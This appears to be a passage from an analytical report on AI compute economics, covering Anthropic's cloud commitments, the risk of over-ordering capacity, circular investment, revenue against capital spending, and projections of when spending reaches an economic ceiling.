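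Better models should raise the revenue from each serving gigawatt, but average revenue across all capacity may not rise. Patel expects labs to use the extra money to shift more capacity to research. If serving capacity earned $65 billion per gigawatt but fell to 30% of the total, the average would be $19.5 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than now.

### The risk of ordering too much

A lab has to order computing capacity a year or two before it knows how much its customers will want. Amodei used round numbers to explain the risk to Dwarkesh Patel in February. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing to start then.

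If revenue grew fivefold, it would be only $250 billion when the trillion-dollar payments began. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said even $800 billion would not save the company. He therefore chose to order enough compute for a strong outcome, but not for another two years of tenfold growth.

A lab that orders too little computing gives up some profit, while one that orders far too much goes bankrupt. A lab can survive a moderate mistake because it can change how it uses its machines. In another of Amodei's examples, a lab pays $100 billion a year for computing and earns $150 billion from half of that computing. Its revenue could fall by a third and still cover the computing bill, and the lab would use the machines its customers no longer needed for research.

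Anthropic turned out to be too cautious about securing compute. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and it had to rent compute from SpaceX at a large premium to keep up with demand.

Anthropic has since promised much more. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the clouds deliver. The Google and Microsoft contracts run until 2033 and the Amazon contract until 2036, so the minimums average about $36 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already above $47 billion in May.

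The SpaceX contracts are more flexible. Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion over their full terms and expects to owe about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. But Zinner reports that from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, so after that it is never committed to much more than three months of payments, or about $9 billion at that rate.

In June, Anthropic had customer contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, equal to 4% of the minimum payments it owes the three cloud providers. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. It is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

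Amodei's caution is hard to reconcile with his forecast for the industry. If customers are to pay trillions of dollars a year for computing in 2029, someone has to order it in 2027 or 2028, when revenue will probably be much lower. If every buyer is as careful as he says a lab must be, orders will fall short of what his forecast requires. They can reach that level only if hyperscalers, chip suppliers and lenders take the risk that labs refuse. Broadcom has begun to do this.

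### Low returns and circular deals

The usual case against the buildout is that AI earns too little to pay for it. According to Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated that the industry needs $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure, while it had only $50–100 billion. In early 2026, Dubach put direct AI revenue at about 15% of AI capital spending.

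That percentage overstates the problem, because a year of capital spending buys equipment that earns money for five or six years. Comparing revenue with the yearly cost is fairer, but the result is still unfavourable. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year, the 50–60 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs and Patel expect at the end of 2026 would cost $0.5–0.9 trillion a year, while the latest reported annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together was roughly $100 billion.

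The two labs use only part of that capacity. Meta uses its chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and the revenue this brings in doesn't appear as AI revenue anywhere. Cloud sales also suggest strong demand. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Amazon's AWS 39%. However, some of that growth comes from the labs' own spending, and that part isn't separate evidence that the final customers will pay.

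24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) similarly argues that the cash-flow projection ignores what the new data centres will earn. The third-quarter results don't support this so far, because spending still outran cash flow even though cloud revenue accelerated.

Dubach compares the buildout to a leveraged buyout, in which an investor borrows to acquire a business and repays the debt from its earnings. A buyout fails if the business underperforms, interest rates rise or the earnings arrive too late. Amodei also worries that the earnings could arrive too late. Dubach adds that the cost of running a model of a given quality is falling so fast that today's chips could become worthless early. The rents on old H100s are evidence against that, at least while the shortage lasts.

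Another objection is that the money circulates among the same companies. Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic, own its shares and buy its models. In 2026, Google invested about $10 billion and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if conditions such as revenue targets are met. Amazon invested $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can spend this money on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and the two companies then count it as revenue.

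Circular funding is too small to account for most of the spending. The full $50 billion would cover 22% of the $231 billion in minimum payments that Anthropic owes the two companies. The other 78% has to come from customers and other investors, and Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in six months shows that many customers are real.

The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens if a lab fails. Google would lose a large customer and the value of its shares in the lab, and might have to pay the rent it has guaranteed at the same time. Broadcom could owe investors up to $29 billion on the first deal while holding notes that Anthropic couldn't repay. Guarantees make lending cheaper because the guarantor's business doesn't depend on the borrower's, but Broadcom's business becomes more dependent on the borrower's with each new deal.

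### The economic ceiling

Even if every investment paid off, spending couldn't keep growing much faster than the economy for long. Amodei expects such a limit even if AI raises economic growth to 10–20% a year.

How soon spending reaches the ceiling depends on how fast it grows relative to the economy:

*years until the ceiling = ln(final share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth of investment ÷ growth of the economy)*

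The table starts from Goldman's figure of $0.86 trillion for 2026, or 0.7% of world output. The growth figures are yearly multiples, so 1.05 means an economy grows 5% a year in current prices.

| Growth of AI investment | Growth of the economy | Reaches 10% of output | Reaches 50% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.05 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 3.0 | 1.20 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 1.7 | 1.05 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 1.7 | 1.20 | 2034 | 2038 |

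If the gigawatts added triple every year at a constant price per gigawatt, investment also triples every year and would reach half of world output by about 2030. Economic growth of 20% a year, far above anything the world has seen, would delay reaching that share by only seven months. If investment instead kept growing at its recent rate of 70% a year, the same economic growth would delay it by more than three years.

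Society would probably resist long before half of economic output went to data centres. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that yearly investment could approach $10 trillion by the end of 2030, which would equal a quarter to a third of the American economy if it were all in the United States. He told Dylan Patel, "Maybe you're right and we just won't allow it."

The ceiling would rise quickly only if AI could do most of the work of expanding the economy, including building more factories, robots and data centres. Dwarkesh Patel thinks output could then double every year, though not within the next five years. Interest rates would rise with growth, perhaps to tens of percent, because lenders could earn that much elsewhere. Amodei's forecast is less extreme, but he finds it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. Without revenue on that scale, investors would have little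 reason to fund spending anywhere near the ceiling.

### What a slowdown would look like

Even if yearly spending stopped growing, computing capacity would keep rising for years, because companies would still add chips at the same rate and each dollar would buy about 30% more computing than the year before. The table assumes that spending stays at its 2026 level and that owners retire no chips. It starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

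| Year | Added, H100-equivalents | Total at year-end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 million | 52 million | 2.6× |
| 2027 | 42 million | 94 million | 1.8× |
| 2028 | 54 million | 148 million | 1.6× |
| 2029 | 70 million | 218 million | 1.5× |

If spending stopped growing, capacity would still quadruple in three years. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect AI progress to stall, since labs could also keep improving their methods and train new models with the computing they had. But labs used to tripling or quadrupling their capacity every year would have to take capacity from other users or expand more slowly.

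Power capacity would grow more slowly than computing capacity. At Patel's 30 gigawatts a year, the total would rise from 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 150 at the end of 2029. If equipment lasted six years, the total would level off at about 180 gigawatts, because owners would then retire as much each year as they installed.

A slowdown would hurt suppliers sooner than the labs. Memory and chip makers are building factories to meet rising orders, and many of those factories will open in 2027 and 2028. If orders were flat by then, prices would probably fall, and the same budget would buy more capacity.

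If investors lost confidence at the start of 2027, most of the capacity due that year would probably still open, and the drop in new capacity would come in 2028 and 2029. SemiAnalysis counts about 60 gigawatts already under construction, and developers are unlikely to abandon half-finished buildings that have tenants.
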